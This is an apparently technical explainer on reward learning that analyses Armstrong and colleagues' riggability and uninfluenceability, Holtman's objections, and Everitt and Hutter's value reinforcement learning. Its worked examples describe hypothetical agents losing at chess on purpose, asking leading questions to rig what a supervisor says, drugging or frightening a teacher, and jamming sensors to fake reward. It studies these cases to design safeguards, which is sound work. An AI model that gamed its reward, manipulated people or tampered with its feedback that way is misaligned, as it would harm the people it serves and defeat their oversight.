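A fair coin decides which side the agent plays. After heads it plays White, and its reward function is R_White, which is 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. After tails it plays Black, and its reward function is R_Black = 1 − R_White, so Black also gets 1 for a draw. Before the toss, the agent may leave this pairing of results and reward functions as it is ("keep") or reverse it ("swap"). Swapping doesn't change which side the agent plays.

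| Action | Coin | Side the agent plays | Reward function | The agent wants to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | heads | White | R_White | win |
| keep | tails | Black | R_Black | avoid losing |
| swap | heads | White | R_Black | avoid winning |
| swap | tails | Black | R_White | lose |

Whichever action the agent takes, it has an even chance of ending up with each reward function. The average is ½R_White + ½R_Black for both actions, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose, ignoring draws, that the agent wins half its games when it tries to win and loses nearly all of them when it tries to lose. Then "keep" is worth 0.5 and "swap" is worth nearly 1, so the agent swaps and then plays as badly as it can.

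Unriggability prevents the agent from making R_White more likely than R_Black, but the agent doesn't need to, because neither function is easier to satisfy in itself. R_White is hard to satisfy when the agent plays White against a competent opponent, and easy when it plays Black. The agent gains by matching the reward function to the side it plays, and this match doesn't show up in the average over the coin flip. Proposition 6 doesn't prevent this either. A White win scores higher by R_White and a Black win scores higher by R_Black, so swapping never makes the outcome worse by both.

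Uninfluenceability does rule this out, provided the agent's actions don't affect how the coin lands. In the environment where the coin will land heads whatever the agent does, keeping makes R_White certain and swapping makes R_Black certain. An η would have to give both reward functions probability 1 in that same environment, which is impossible, as with μ_BD.

Everitt and Hutter, who credit the term to Armstrong and colleagues, describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output does not depend on the agent's actions. Taken literally, this description fits the chess process and is closer to unriggability. Armstrong and colleagues confirm, however, that the two designs Everitt and Hutter present as uninfluenceable do satisfy Definition 2.

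### Theorem 4, a partial converse

Uninfluenceability implies unriggability, and ξ2 and the chess game show that the reverse fails. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove a partial converse. According to their Theorem 4, if ρ is unriggable for a prior ξ, then there is another learning process ρ′, and another prior ξ′ over a possibly larger set of environments, such that

- ξ′ gives the same probability as ξ to every observation, after every history and action;
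- ρ′ has the same expected reward function as ρ after every complete history;
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The larger set can always be the set of all deterministic environments. A deterministic environment specifies one observation for each sequence of actions the agent might take. With one round, two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 × 2 = 4 such environments, which are the four in the career example. With two rounds, there are 64 environments but only 16 complete histories. As the episode gets longer, η′ assigns reward functions to far more environments than there are histories to match, so Armstrong and colleagues find it unsurprising that some assignment works.

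The proof builds ξ′ and η′ one round at a time. For ξ′, the next reply to each possible sequence of actions is drawn at random, with the probabilities that ξ gives after the corresponding history. Replies to different sequences are drawn independently. As a result, ξ′ and ξ give the same probabilities for what the agent will see, though the agent follows only one sequence and never sees the replies to the others.

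To build η′, start from the reward function that the agent expects at the outset, e_ρ(h_0). Each action and observation then moves the forecast by some amount:

τ(h_m a o) = e_ρ(h_m a o) − e_ρ(h_m)

For a given environment, η′ is the starting forecast plus the movements τ for every sequence of actions on its list, including those the agent won't take.

Because ρ is unriggable, its forecasts form a martingale, so the changes in forecast that could follow any given action average to zero. The agent's history contains no information about the freshly drawn responses to actions it didn't take, so the changes for those actions cancel when the agent averages η′ over the environments still possible. Only the changes along its actual path remain. Adding them to the starting forecast gives e_ρ(h_n), so ρ′ has the same expected reward function as ρ. If ρ were riggable, the changes after some action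 would not average to zero, and actions the agent never took would distort the result.

### Checking the example

Under ξ2, the child's starting forecast is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½(R_B − R_D), which moves the forecast to R_B. Hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount. Each environment contains one reply from each parent, so η′ adds both movements to the starting forecast. The last column uses the earlier scores, 10 for R_B and 1 for R_D.

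| Environment | Reward function under η′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| μ_BB | (3/2)R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| μ_BD | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DB | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| μ_DD | (3/2)R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", μ_BB and μ_BD are left with equal probability. Their average is

½((3/2)R_B − ½R_D) + ½(½R_B + ½R_D) = R_B

which is what ρ gives. In scores, 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10. If the father says "doctor", μ_BD and μ_DD are left, and they average to R_D, or 1.

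Other assignments also work, such as the one Armstrong and colleagues give, with 2R_B in μ_BB, 2R_D in μ_DD and zero reward in the two environments where the parents disagree. Half of 2R_B is again R_B. An even simpler solution for ξ2 is to keep ρ and change the prior to ξ1. The child would see "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, and ρ is uninfluenceable under ξ1.

### What a negative weight means

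No probability in the table is negative. In μ_BB, η′ assigns probability 1 to a single reward function, 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D. An agent with this function would be rewarded for banking success and penalized for higher R_D. If R_B and R_D counted separate things, the agent would give up one unit of R_B to remove more than three units of R_D, a trade neither parent asked for.

The child never acts on such a goal, because it can't learn from one answer that it is in μ_BB. It acts only on averages, in which the unwanted part cancels. The cancellation breaks down if the child can learn more, as in a variant that Armstrong and colleagues consider. The parents write down their answers, the child chooses a parent, and then it sees both answers, though only the chosen parent's answer counts. A child who sees "banker" from the mother and "doctor" from the father knows that it is in μ_BD. Its reward function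 must then be R_B if it chose the mother and R_D if it chose the father, so no η on the original four environments can work, even with negative weights.

The theorem still holds, but it needs a longer list of environments. Each of the two choices now has four possible observations, which makes 16 deterministic environments. In 12 of them, what the parents have already written depends on whom the child will choose. Armstrong and colleagues call these 12 impossible, yet ξ′ gives each of the 16 a probability of 1/16. For every impossible environment in which the child's choice changes the writing one way, there is another in which it changes the writing the opposite way, so the child's forecasts are the same as in the original story.

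Suppose the child chooses the father and sees that both parents wrote "banker". It still doesn't know what it would have seen after choosing the mother, so four environments remain. In two of them, the mother's answer would still have been "banker", and η′ gives (3/2)R_B − ½R_D. In the other two, it would have been "doctor", and η′ gives ½R_B + ½R_D. The average is R_B, as it should be. The theorem relies on the child remaining unsure, even after reading both answers, what they would have been had it chosen differently.

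### Why the chess agent still swaps

In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues summarise Theorem 4 as the claim that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is sufficiently large. This is looser than the theorem, because under ξ2 the set already contains every deterministic environment and the original process is still influenceable. The theorem replaces the process, the prior or both, and keeps only the forecasts and the expected reward functions.

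The expected reward functions and the forecasts determine what the agent does. The value of a history h_n is the reward that the expected reward function e_ρ(h_n) assigns to h_n itself. If ρ and ρ′ have the same expected reward functions, and ξ and ξ′ give the same forecasts, then every policy has the same value under (ρ, ξ) as under (ρ′, ξ′), and the same policies are optimal. Armstrong and colleagues note this feature of the theorem. An agent that swaps under ρ will therefore swap under ρ′.

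Applied to the chess game, the construction gives four environments that differ in how the coin lands after each action.

| Coin after "keep" | Coin after "swap" | Reward function under η′ |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | ½R_White + ½R_Black |
| tails | tails | ½R_White + ½R_Black |
| heads | tails | (3/2)R_White − ½R_Black |
| tails | heads | (3/2)R_Black − ½R_White |

The agent's choice doesn't affect a real coin, so only the top two rows describe the actual game. Since R_White and R_Black always add up to 1, the reward in those rows is ½ whatever happens on the board. The agent cares who wins only because of the bottom two rows, which describe cases that can't occur.

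What has happened is easier to see in a version without negative weights. The prior gives probability 1/2 to each of the bottom two rows and 0 to the others. The third row has reward function R_White, and the fourth has R_Black. Every result of the toss still has probability 1/2, but the original learning process is now uninfluenceable, because in the third row keeping leads to heads and swapping leads to tails, and both lead to R_White. Here the agent has a fixed goal, and "swap" changes which side it plays. If its goal is a White victory, swapping gives it the black pieces and it loses on purpose. The agent makes the same moves as before, and the chess game is still ruined.

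Theorem 4 can also make a bad choice look acceptable. In the coin example from the previous section, an unriggable agent took action a although all four of its reward functions, R₁ to R₄, ranked every result of a′ higher. The theorem gives an uninfluenceable process, ρ′, that leads to the same behaviour, and uninfluenceable processes never sacrifice reward with certainty. The same action no longer counts as a certain sacrifice because ρ′ uses different reward functions. One of them scores a′H, a′T, aH and aT at 1, 5, 2 and −2, so the best result of a beats the worst result of a′.

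*Learning and manipulating learning* calls unriggability a syntactic condition, about the algebra of the updates, and uninfluenceability a semantic one, about what the updates refer to. The post describes the two as almost equivalent. That is true for predicting behaviour, but the difference matters a good deal for safety, because uninfluenceability protects against the swap only if the list of environments accurately describes what the agent's actions can and can't change. A designer who includes environments where the agent controls the coin can satisfy Definition 2 and still get an agent that loses its games on purpose.

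### Repairing a riggable process by algebra

Since unriggability is an algebraic condition, algebra can also impose it on a process that lacks it. Armstrong and colleagues show how in an appendix. They choose a default policy and compute the average reward function that the agent would learn by following it. For every action, they then work out how far the action would shift that average, and subtract the shift from whatever the agent learns afterwards. In a single round, the correction for an action a is

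T(a) = e_ρ(h_0) − Σ_o P(o | a, ξ) · e_ρ(a o)

where e_ρ(h_0) is the average under the default policy. A history that would have taught the agent R now teaches it R + T(a). For longer episodes they repeat the step round by round, measuring each action's shift against the corrected forecast from the round before. The corrected forecasts satisfy the martingale condition by construction.

Suppose the mother says "banker" with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.5, and asking the mother is the default. The average to preserve is then 0.6R_B + 0.4R_D. Asking the father gives an average of 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D, so the correction adds 0.1R_B − 0.1R_D to whichever reward function he names. If he says "banker", the child adopts 1.1R_B − 0.1R_D, which scores 10.9. If he says "doctor", the child adopts 0.1R_B + 0.9R_D, which scores 1.9. The average score is 6.4, the same as for asking the mother,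 so the child no longer has an incentive to prefer her. The correction also works in the relabelled version of this example, where the child asked the mother even though doing so scored one point lower under both reward functions. Asking her is still worth 1, but asking the father is now worth 2.

Armstrong and colleagues use a smaller example to show a side effect. The agent chooses a or a′, then sees o or o′ with equal probability. After a, it always learns R. After a′, it learns R if it sees o and R′ if it sees o′. With a as the default, the average to preserve is R. Action a′ gives an average of ½R + ½R′, so its correction is ½R − ½R′.

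| History | Learned originally | Learned after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| a, then o or o′ | R | R |
| a′, then o | R | (3/2)R − ½R′ |
| a′, then o′ | R′ | ½R + ½R′ |

The two repaired functions that can follow a′ average to R, as required. But one of them, (3/2)R − ½R′, lies outside the convex hull of R and R′, which is the set of blends whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Its weights add up to 1, but the weight on R′ is negative.

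In Theorem 4, a function of this kind could remain just one part of an average. Here the agent adopts it, after an ordinary observation from which it used to learn plain R. If R counts cakes and R′ counts pies, the original agent would at worst have been indifferent to pies, while the repaired one will destroy them when doing so loses it few enough cakes. A designer who had only checked that R, R′ and all their blends were harmless would have missed this function.

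The repair also depends on the choice of default. With a′ as the default, the average to preserve would be ½R + ½R′, and the agent would learn that blend after a. The repair doesn't change anything for the chess agent, because keeping and swapping already have the same average. Both corrections are therefore zero, and the swap remains possible. To make a process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues instead use a counterfactual construction, which defines the reward function as what the agent would have learned under the default policy.

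## Why an uninfluenceable process can still reward manipulation

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can't change its reward function, but it can still change the people around it, and some reward functions reward it for doing so. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) imagines owners who want a machine to make people happy. They can't express happiness as a formula, so they start with a reward function that counts smiling people. The agent exploits this by giving people drugs that make them smile, so the owners switch to a function that counts only smiling people who are not on such drugs. Holtman has since used this example to argue against uninfluenceability.

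### Drugging the teacher

Suppose a learning process ignores all evidence and always returns R_S, which measures how much the teacher smiles over the whole history:

P(R_S | h_n, ρ) = 1 for every h_n

Holtman's objection then goes as follows.

1. The process is uninfluenceable. If η assigns R_S to every environment, the agent's average over environments is always R_S, so Definition 2 holds under any prior.
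2. The agent maximises Equation 8, which here is just the expected amount of smiling.
3. Drugs produce more smiling than good service does.
4. The agent therefore drugs the teacher.
5. A property named uninfluenceability ought to prevent this, and it doesn't.

Only the last step is open to much dispute. A defender can reply that the agent hasn't tampered with any feedback, since the process uses none. By the distinction drawn earlier, this is reward gaming, because the designer chose a bad reward function and the agent exploited it. Holtman objects that the distinction does little to help the teacher. Armstrong and colleagues cut every chain of arrows from the policy to the reward function, as they intended, but the policy still affects the reward through the history, which the teacher's mind helps produce.

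The problem also arises when the process does learn. Suppose the environment determines, with equal probability, whether the teacher values cheerfulness or calm, and an honest question reveals which. Good service scores 5 either way. A stimulant scores 20 for cheerfulness and 0 for calm, and a sedative does the reverse. Giving a drug at random scores 10 on average, while asking first and giving the matching drug scores 20. The agent therefore learns what the teacher actually values and uses that knowledge to choose the drug.

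### A prior that denies a real influence

Definition 2 refers to the agent's prior, which may be wrong. Holtman also worries about cases where the agent can influence what it learns but its prior rules this out. Such an agent has strange beliefs about its surroundings and could behave dangerously or just very inefficiently. Holtman didn't find a toy example that made this clear, but the robot that asks its supervisor about paper clips and pencils can serve as one.

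The supervisor is equally likely to want paper clips or pencils. The supervisor answers a neutral question truthfully but always answers "paper clips" to a leading one, and the robot adopts whatever answer it hears. But the robot's prior contains only two environments, one in which the supervisor says "paper clips" to both phrasings and one in which the supervisor says "pencils" to both. This prior has the same structure as ξ1, with two phrasings in place of two parents, so the process is uninfluenceable.

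The robot sees neither advantage nor harm in the leading question. If that question is slightly quicker to ask, the robot asks it, hears "paper clips", and half the time makes them for someone who wanted pencils. Experience doesn't correct this. After twenty supervisors, the robot is certain that all twenty wanted paper clips, because its prior gives zero probability to worlds where the phrasing matters, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

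An accurate prior would give probability 1/2 to a supervisor who answers "pencils" to the neutral question and "paper clips" to the leading one. The same learning rule would then be riggable, because asking the leading question raises the probability of "paper clips" from 0.5 to 1. If paper clips were easier to make, this robot would ask the leading question on purpose. The supervisor is no better off with the first robot than with the second, but a designer could at least find the second robot's fault by checking Definition 3.

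Holtman also thinks that Armstrong and colleagues should have asked how to constrain the actual environment before looking for conditions on the learning process. Here, the designer could have somebody else write the question in fixed neutral wording, so that the robot couldn't choose the phrasing and its simple prior would be true. Holtman sees manipulation of a supervisor as a general problem, not one especially tied to machine learning. It can arise wherever rewards depend on something indirect that a player can influence, such as another person's verdict. Holtman would still like agents to be uninfluenceable, but expects this mathematical approach to fail.

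### A fixed goal with the same behaviour

The smile example depends on a poorly chosen reward function. A more general version of the objection follows from Equation 8 and applies to every learning process, however riggable. The agent always maximises R^ρ, the inner sum of that equation, which is a single fixed reward function. Now let ρ* be the process that returns R^ρ with certainty after every history. It is uninfluenceable under any prior, for the same reason as the smile process. The value of a policy under ρ* is

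V(h_m, ρ*, π, ξ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) · R^ρ(h_n) = V(h_m, ρ, π, ξ)

Every policy therefore has the same value under both processes from every history, so the same policies are optimal. Theorem 4 also swaps one process for another without changing behaviour, but it applies only when the original process is unriggable, because its swap preserves the whole expected reward function after each history. The swap to ρ* preserves only the score that each history gets from the reward functions learned in it, so it works for riggable processes too.

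In the parent example, the numbers are easy to list.

| History | Score by R_B | Score by R_D | Function learned under ρ | R^ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB | 10 | 1 | R_B | 10 |
| MD | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |
| FB | 10 | 1 | R_B | 10 |
| FD | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

R^ρ gives a reward of 10 if the child hears "banker" and 1 if it hears "doctor". A child with this goal wants to hear "banker", not to get advice, and the value of asking each parent is the same as before.

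The last column doesn't depend on the prior, so its four numbers are the same under ξ1, where ρ is uninfluenceable, ξ2, where it is only unriggable, and ξ3, where it is riggable. Even under ξ3 alone, the numbers are consistent with both the riggable ρ and the uninfluenceable ρ*. This is why Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that one can't deduce from R^ρ whether ρ is riggable.

Whether a choice sacrifices reward with certainty also depends on whether the process is described by ρ or ρ*. When the child under ξ3 asks the mother despite the penalty of 1, the choice is a certain sacrifice under ρ. It sacrifices nothing under ρ*, because the only reward function there is R^ρ, which assigns higher reward to asking the mother.

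The post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* tells two stories about the parents. In the first, they have separate opinions, as under ξ2. In the second, a ghost has an opinion about the career, possesses whichever parent the robot decides to ask, and answers through them. The four histories have the same probabilities in both stories, but only the ghost story is uninfluenceable. Under ξ2, the father's diary could make him the better parent to ask, whereas the ghost's diary would change the odds for both parents equally.

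This is an advantage of the ghost story. ρ* also stays uninfluenceable whatever diaries the child finds, but it lacks this advantage, because a child who maximises R^ρ and reads that the father leans towards "banker" will still go to the father.

Unless the reward functions are limited in some way, uninfluenceability rules out no deterministic policy. The argument starts from a policy instead of a learning process. Holtman describes a reward function that gives an agent 1 point whenever it does what a chosen policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, to show that any behaviour can count as economically rational. Adding up the points over an episode gives a reward function on complete histories, and a process that always returns this function is uninfluenceable. If the chosen policy is deterministic, it is then optimal, even if it consists of drugging the teacher or losing at chess on purpose.

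### What the property restricts once the reward functions are fixed

The natural reply is that nobody would have offered the child R^ρ. The child was supposed to choose between R_B and R_D, and the property is a criterion for how it makes that choice.

When the options are fixed this way, uninfluenceability changes behaviour. Take ξ3 and the penalty of 1 again, but allow only R_B and R_D. There is only one possible environment, so η gives R_B some probability α, which is the same whichever parent the child asks. Asking the mother is worth 9α and asking the father is worth 1 + 9α. For any α, the child therefore asks the father, while the child with the riggable process asks the mother.

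The same protection against certain sacrifice can cover the teacher. An agent with an uninfluenceable process won't drug the teacher if every permitted reward function scores the worst result of ordinary service above the best result of drugging the teacher. A riggable agent with the same functions still might, if the drug changed which function it learned. Uninfluenceability is therefore useful only after someone has chosen a good set of functions, and a set containing R_S isn't good. Holtman's example is an objection to leaving that choice outside the definition.

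A designer could also restrict the form of the functions. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, not on the whole history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines whether some tasks cannot be expressed by any such function, and R^ρ can be such a task. Suppose the child later works in a bank or a hospital, and the state records only where it works. Then "reward banking" and "reward medicine" are Markov, but "reward banking if a parent said 'banker', and medicine if a parent said 'doctor'" is not, because the same job would earn different rewards after different conversations.

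This restriction blocks the swap to ρ* only if the state leaves out what the parents said. An agent that needs to remember their answer will usually have it in its state, which makes R^ρ Markov again. The restriction doesn't affect the smile example, since a smile is a feature of the current state.

### Other reasons to influence people

Uninfluenceability removes an agent's incentive to manipulate people to change what it will learn, but the agent may have other incentives to do so. Its reward may depend on how people feel, or people may help or hinder it in getting reward. It may even press people to reveal their preferences so that it can learn them accurately.

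Holtman has conceded a similar limit in another design, an agent with a button that lets people change its utility function. The agent is built to be indifferent to whether they press it, but Holtman agreed with a commenter that it could still influence people in other ways. For example, an agent rewarded for petrol cars might start a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun. Holtman considers this influence harmless, and sees the button as a way to correct harmful influence once people notice it, without the agent resisting. This is a more modest aim than preventing manipulation, and influence that nobody notices would go uncorrected.

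A stricter approach is to design the agent so that it gains nothing by changing the teacher's state of mind. In the causal diagrams that Holtman uses, a variable lies on a path to value if a chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to the reward. If there is no such chain, the agent has no incentive to control the variable. Applying this to a teacher requires a model that represents the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment, which the 2020 diagrams don't do.

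The separation between data and states that Armstrong discusses partly solves this problem. If smiles appear only in the data, which the reward function doesn't score, R_S isn't a permitted reward function.

A reward function that doesn't mention the teacher can still give the agent a reason to manipulate them. Suppose it counts only cakes, and a frightened teacher bakes two more cakes than a calm one. Threatening the teacher then increases the agent's reward, because the fear leads to extra cakes. Removing this incentive would require the agent to plan as if fear had no effect on baking.

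Holtman's design for an agent with an input terminal is an example of this kind of planning. People use the terminal to send the agent improved reward functions. A naive version of the agent can either make 10 paper clips or use the terminal to give itself a function with a reward of 10^10000 per step, so it uses the terminal. It would fight for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. The safer version plans as if the function now on the terminal will score all its future steps. It then gains nothing by entering a new function, so it makes the paper clips.

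However, the safer agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal. The terminal is also made of metal, which the agent could turn into paper clips. Holtman recommends constraining the environment by putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of scrap closer by, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get metal. This is harder to do for a teacher, who has to be near the agent to see what it does.

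An agent that is indifferent to the teacher's mood also has no reason to avoid ruining it. A nursing robot can't be indifferent to its patients' condition, because its job is to improve it. Holtman notes that deleting every reward from the diagram would reliably produce indifference, but would also disconnect the agent's behaviour from its purpose.

The post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests judging the outcome instead, so that a reward learning process would count as honest if people's final values didn't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. An AI that would make people love smiling if it started out favouring smiles, and love frowning if it started out favouring frowns, fails this test. But an AI that would make everyone obedient whatever it started out favouring passes, because people would end up with the same values each time. The test also requires establishing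 people's final values, and *Reward learning summary* describes human values as underdefined and changeable even given fixed assumptions for inferring them from behaviour.

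## Value reinforcement learning, with reward as evidence of a fixed utility

Unriggability and uninfluenceability are properties of a whole learning process, but a designer could instead keep a riggable process and forbid the actions that would rig it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) takes this approach to prevent wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, for example by altering a sensor so that it always reports the maximum.

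People can easily direct an ordinary reinforcement learner by rewarding results they like, but a capable enough learner has a reason to wirehead. One alternative is to give the agent a utility function that scores the state of the world, as represented in the agent's own model, and leaves out the reward signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard illustrates the idea with a personal reason not to become a meth addict, which is that Hibbard's model of the world predicts addiction would destroy Hibbard's concern for health and family. However, somebody has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal representation, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network. Value reinforcement learning (VRL) keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about which utility function is right.

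### One action, two sets of beliefs

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors. A person, the principal, has a true utility function u\*, which the agent doesn't know. It plays the part of the correct reward function, except that it scores states and not histories. The principal looks at the state and issues an inner reward, u\*(s). Before this reaches the agent, it passes through a delusion d_s, a function from rewards to rewards that is itself part of the state. The agent observes

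r = d_s(u\*(s))

The function d_s leaves every reward unchanged if the sensors work, and turns every reward into 1 if the agent has jammed its sensor at 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there. C covers what is valuable. It starts from a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions, and C(r | s) is the total prior weight of the candidates that give state s a utility of r. After observing r in s, the agent updates by

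C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The agent discards every candidate that disagrees with the reward and rescales the rest. This update takes the observed reward at face value, as if it were the inner reward.

B and C differ when a sensor is compromised. Suppose there are three possible rewards and the agent has no idea which chess positions are good. In a position s where the sensor is jammed at 1, C(1 | s) is 1/3, while B(1 | s) is 1.

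### Losing at chess and faking the reward

The VRL value of an action is

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

As in Equation 8, the agent scores each outcome by the functions it will believe in afterwards. But the only candidates left after the update are those with u(s) = r, so the sum over u is just r, and

V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises this same value, so the learning hasn't removed the incentive to wirehead. The identity holds only if each reward the agent expects to see is consistent with at least one candidate, a condition Everitt and Hutter leave unstated. Otherwise C(r | s) is 0 and the update divides zero by zero.

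In their example, an unconstrained VRL agent can reach a neutral chess position or a lost one, and can combine either with any delusion. There are two candidate utility functions, and u₁ is the true one.

| Candidate | Prior | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Under the agent's prior, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent should not lose. But if it loses and jams the sensor at 1, it becomes certain of u₂, because a reward of 1 for a lost position is impossible under u₁. Losing is worth 1 under u₂, so the agent loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that the principal wanted it to lose.

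An ordinary reinforcement learner would also jam the sensor, but would have no reason to lose, because a jammed sensor reports 1 in either position. The VRL agent needs to lose because no candidate gives the neutral position a utility of 1, so a faked 1 there would not be evidence for any candidate. (Everitt and Hutter value the neutral position at 0 under every delusion, which amounts to keeping the prior when no candidate fits the reward.) In this example, treating reward as evidence makes the agent play worse.

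### Consistency-preserving actions

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is a constraint. An action is consistency-preserving (CP) if, in every state it might lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

The agent must predict each reward with the probability that its beliefs about utility imply. The constrained agent takes the CP action with the highest V. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one CP action exists, and that B and C agree wherever the sensors work.

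The designer can run the test by querying the agent's probabilities, without listing the ways to tamper with a sensor or examining the agent's internals to find out whether it has tampered with one. The jammed sensor fails the test because 1 and 1/3 differ.

Lemma 13 in the 2016 paper shows what a CP action does to the agent's beliefs. Take any state the action might lead to and average the posterior probability of a candidate u over the rewards the agent might see:

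Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

= Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

= C(u) · Σ_r [u(s) = r]

= C(u)

The first step uses the CP condition and the update rule. The last step holds because u gives s exactly one utility. The agent therefore expects its later beliefs to match its current ones on average, which is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. It can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't tell someone whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Wireheading would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

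Theorem 14 follows by putting this average into the value:

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent ranks its permitted actions by how good the resulting states are under its current beliefs about utility, so it avoids wireheading in the same sense as an agent with a hand-written utility function. The theorem also has a shorter proof. Without the constraint, V is the expected reward under B. The CP condition lets one replace B(r | s) with C(r | s), and the expected reward under C is the average of u(s) over the candidates.

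This constraint can be compared with unriggability by treating the state and the reward together as the agent's observation. It removes actions until the learning process is unriggable for those that remain. It is slightly stricter than Definition 3 because it preserves the expected probability of each candidate, not only the candidates' average, and does so separately in each possible state. The agent therefore never sacrifices reward with certainty when choosing among permitted actions, because if every candidate ranked all the results of a′ above all the results of a, Theorem 14 would give a′ the higher value. However, the constraint doesn't make the process uninfluenceable, because it permits some delusions.

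### Which delusions pass the test

Everitt and Hutter return to the chess example and correctly conclude that the constrained agent values the neutral position at 0 and losing at −1/3, and so doesn't lose. They also write that two delusions, one that reverses the sign of the reward and one that always reports 0, are consistency-preserving in both positions. But neither satisfies their definition in the lost position.

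We can check this by applying each delusion to the inner reward for losing, which the agent expects to be −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.

| Sensor in the lost position | B(−1) | B(0) | B(1) | Matches C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | yes |
| sign reversed | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | no |
| always reports 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| always reports 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

In the neutral position both delusions do pass, harmlessly, because the inner reward is certain to be 0 and neither changes it.

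The slip doesn't affect the conclusion about what the constrained agent does, but if a programmer took the permitted delusions from the example instead of the definition, the agent would again lose on purpose. Losing with the sign reversed has a VRL value of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, which is higher than the value of the neutral position.

With finitely many rewards, a delusion passes in a given state only if it shuffles rewards that are equally likely under C in that state. If it merged two possible rewards into one, some reward that is possible under C would never appear. A constant delusion can therefore pass only in states where all the candidates give the same reward.

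Reversing the reward's sign passes if each candidate has a prior of 1/2, because losing then yields −1 or 1 with equal probability, whether or not the sign is reversed. But if u₁ is true, the principal issues −1, the agent sees 1, and it becomes certain of u₂, just as it becomes certain of u₁ if u₂ is true. The agent always becomes certain of the wrong utility, even though its average posterior is still 1/2 on each. Like the chess swap, this process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence it.

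Unlike the chess swap, the reversal gives the agent no incentive to carry it out. With equal priors, losing and the neutral position are both worth 0, with or without the reversal. Everitt and Hutter rely on this lack of incentive. They assume that the sensors keep working unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, and they argue that interference usually has some downside for the agent, so an agent that gains nothing by it won't interfere. They need the same assumption to justify the update rule, which is correct Bayesian learning only while the observed reward equals the inner reward.

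They also expect the agent to prefer a more informed belief about utility, since modifying a signal can never make it more informative. That argument doesn't cover reversing the signal, which loses no information but does harm when the agent takes the reversed signal at face value. The one-action agent also can't prefer information, because it has no decisions left to make after it learns anything.

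Theorem 14 also does not rule out delusions that the agent did not choose. The agent may break its sensor by accident, or another person may tamper with it. The test can only detect a delusion that B predicts.

### A toy model with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a small program with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states, meaning everything apart from the sensor, with one of four delusions. The delusions leave the reward unchanged, reverse its sign, fix it at −3 or fix it at 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions are built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and the prior gives more weight to the simpler ones. The agent chooses its state directly.

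The ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a state with the reward fixed at 3. The constrained agent picked only from states that passed the CP test, and under most parameter settings these were exactly the states with a working sensor. States that reversed the reward's sign usually failed the test, which Everitt and Hutter attribute to asymmetries in the prior. This explanation fits the calculation above better than it fits their chess example, where the prior is also asymmetric.

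The program checks the algebra more than it tests the design. Everitt and Hutter generated B from a known prior and known delusions, so a matching C had to exist. They also gave the agent two states guaranteed to be free of delusion, and it used these to work out C.

### Getting B and C to agree

Most model-based agents already have something like B, so the practical question is where C comes from. In a state known to be free of delusion, B and C must agree, which gives one equation for each reward:

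B(r | s) = Σ_u C(u) · [u(s) = r]

The unknowns are the prior weights C(u). The toy model has ten of them, and two clean states with seven rewards each give 14 equations, which the program solved by least squares. One state would give only seven equations, which is too few for ten unknowns. In general, the number of clean states must be at least the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards.

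Which states are clean also matters. In the chess example, one clean lost position is enough to determine C. The agent expects −1 there with probability 2/3, and only u₁ assigns −1 to that position, so C(u₁) is 2/3. A clean neutral position would not help distinguish the two candidates, because both assign it 0.

A designer could instead begin with C and construct B from it, but would then have to specify how each state distorts the inner reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that a designer who could do that could tell the agent to maximise the inner reward directly, and would hardly need VRL.

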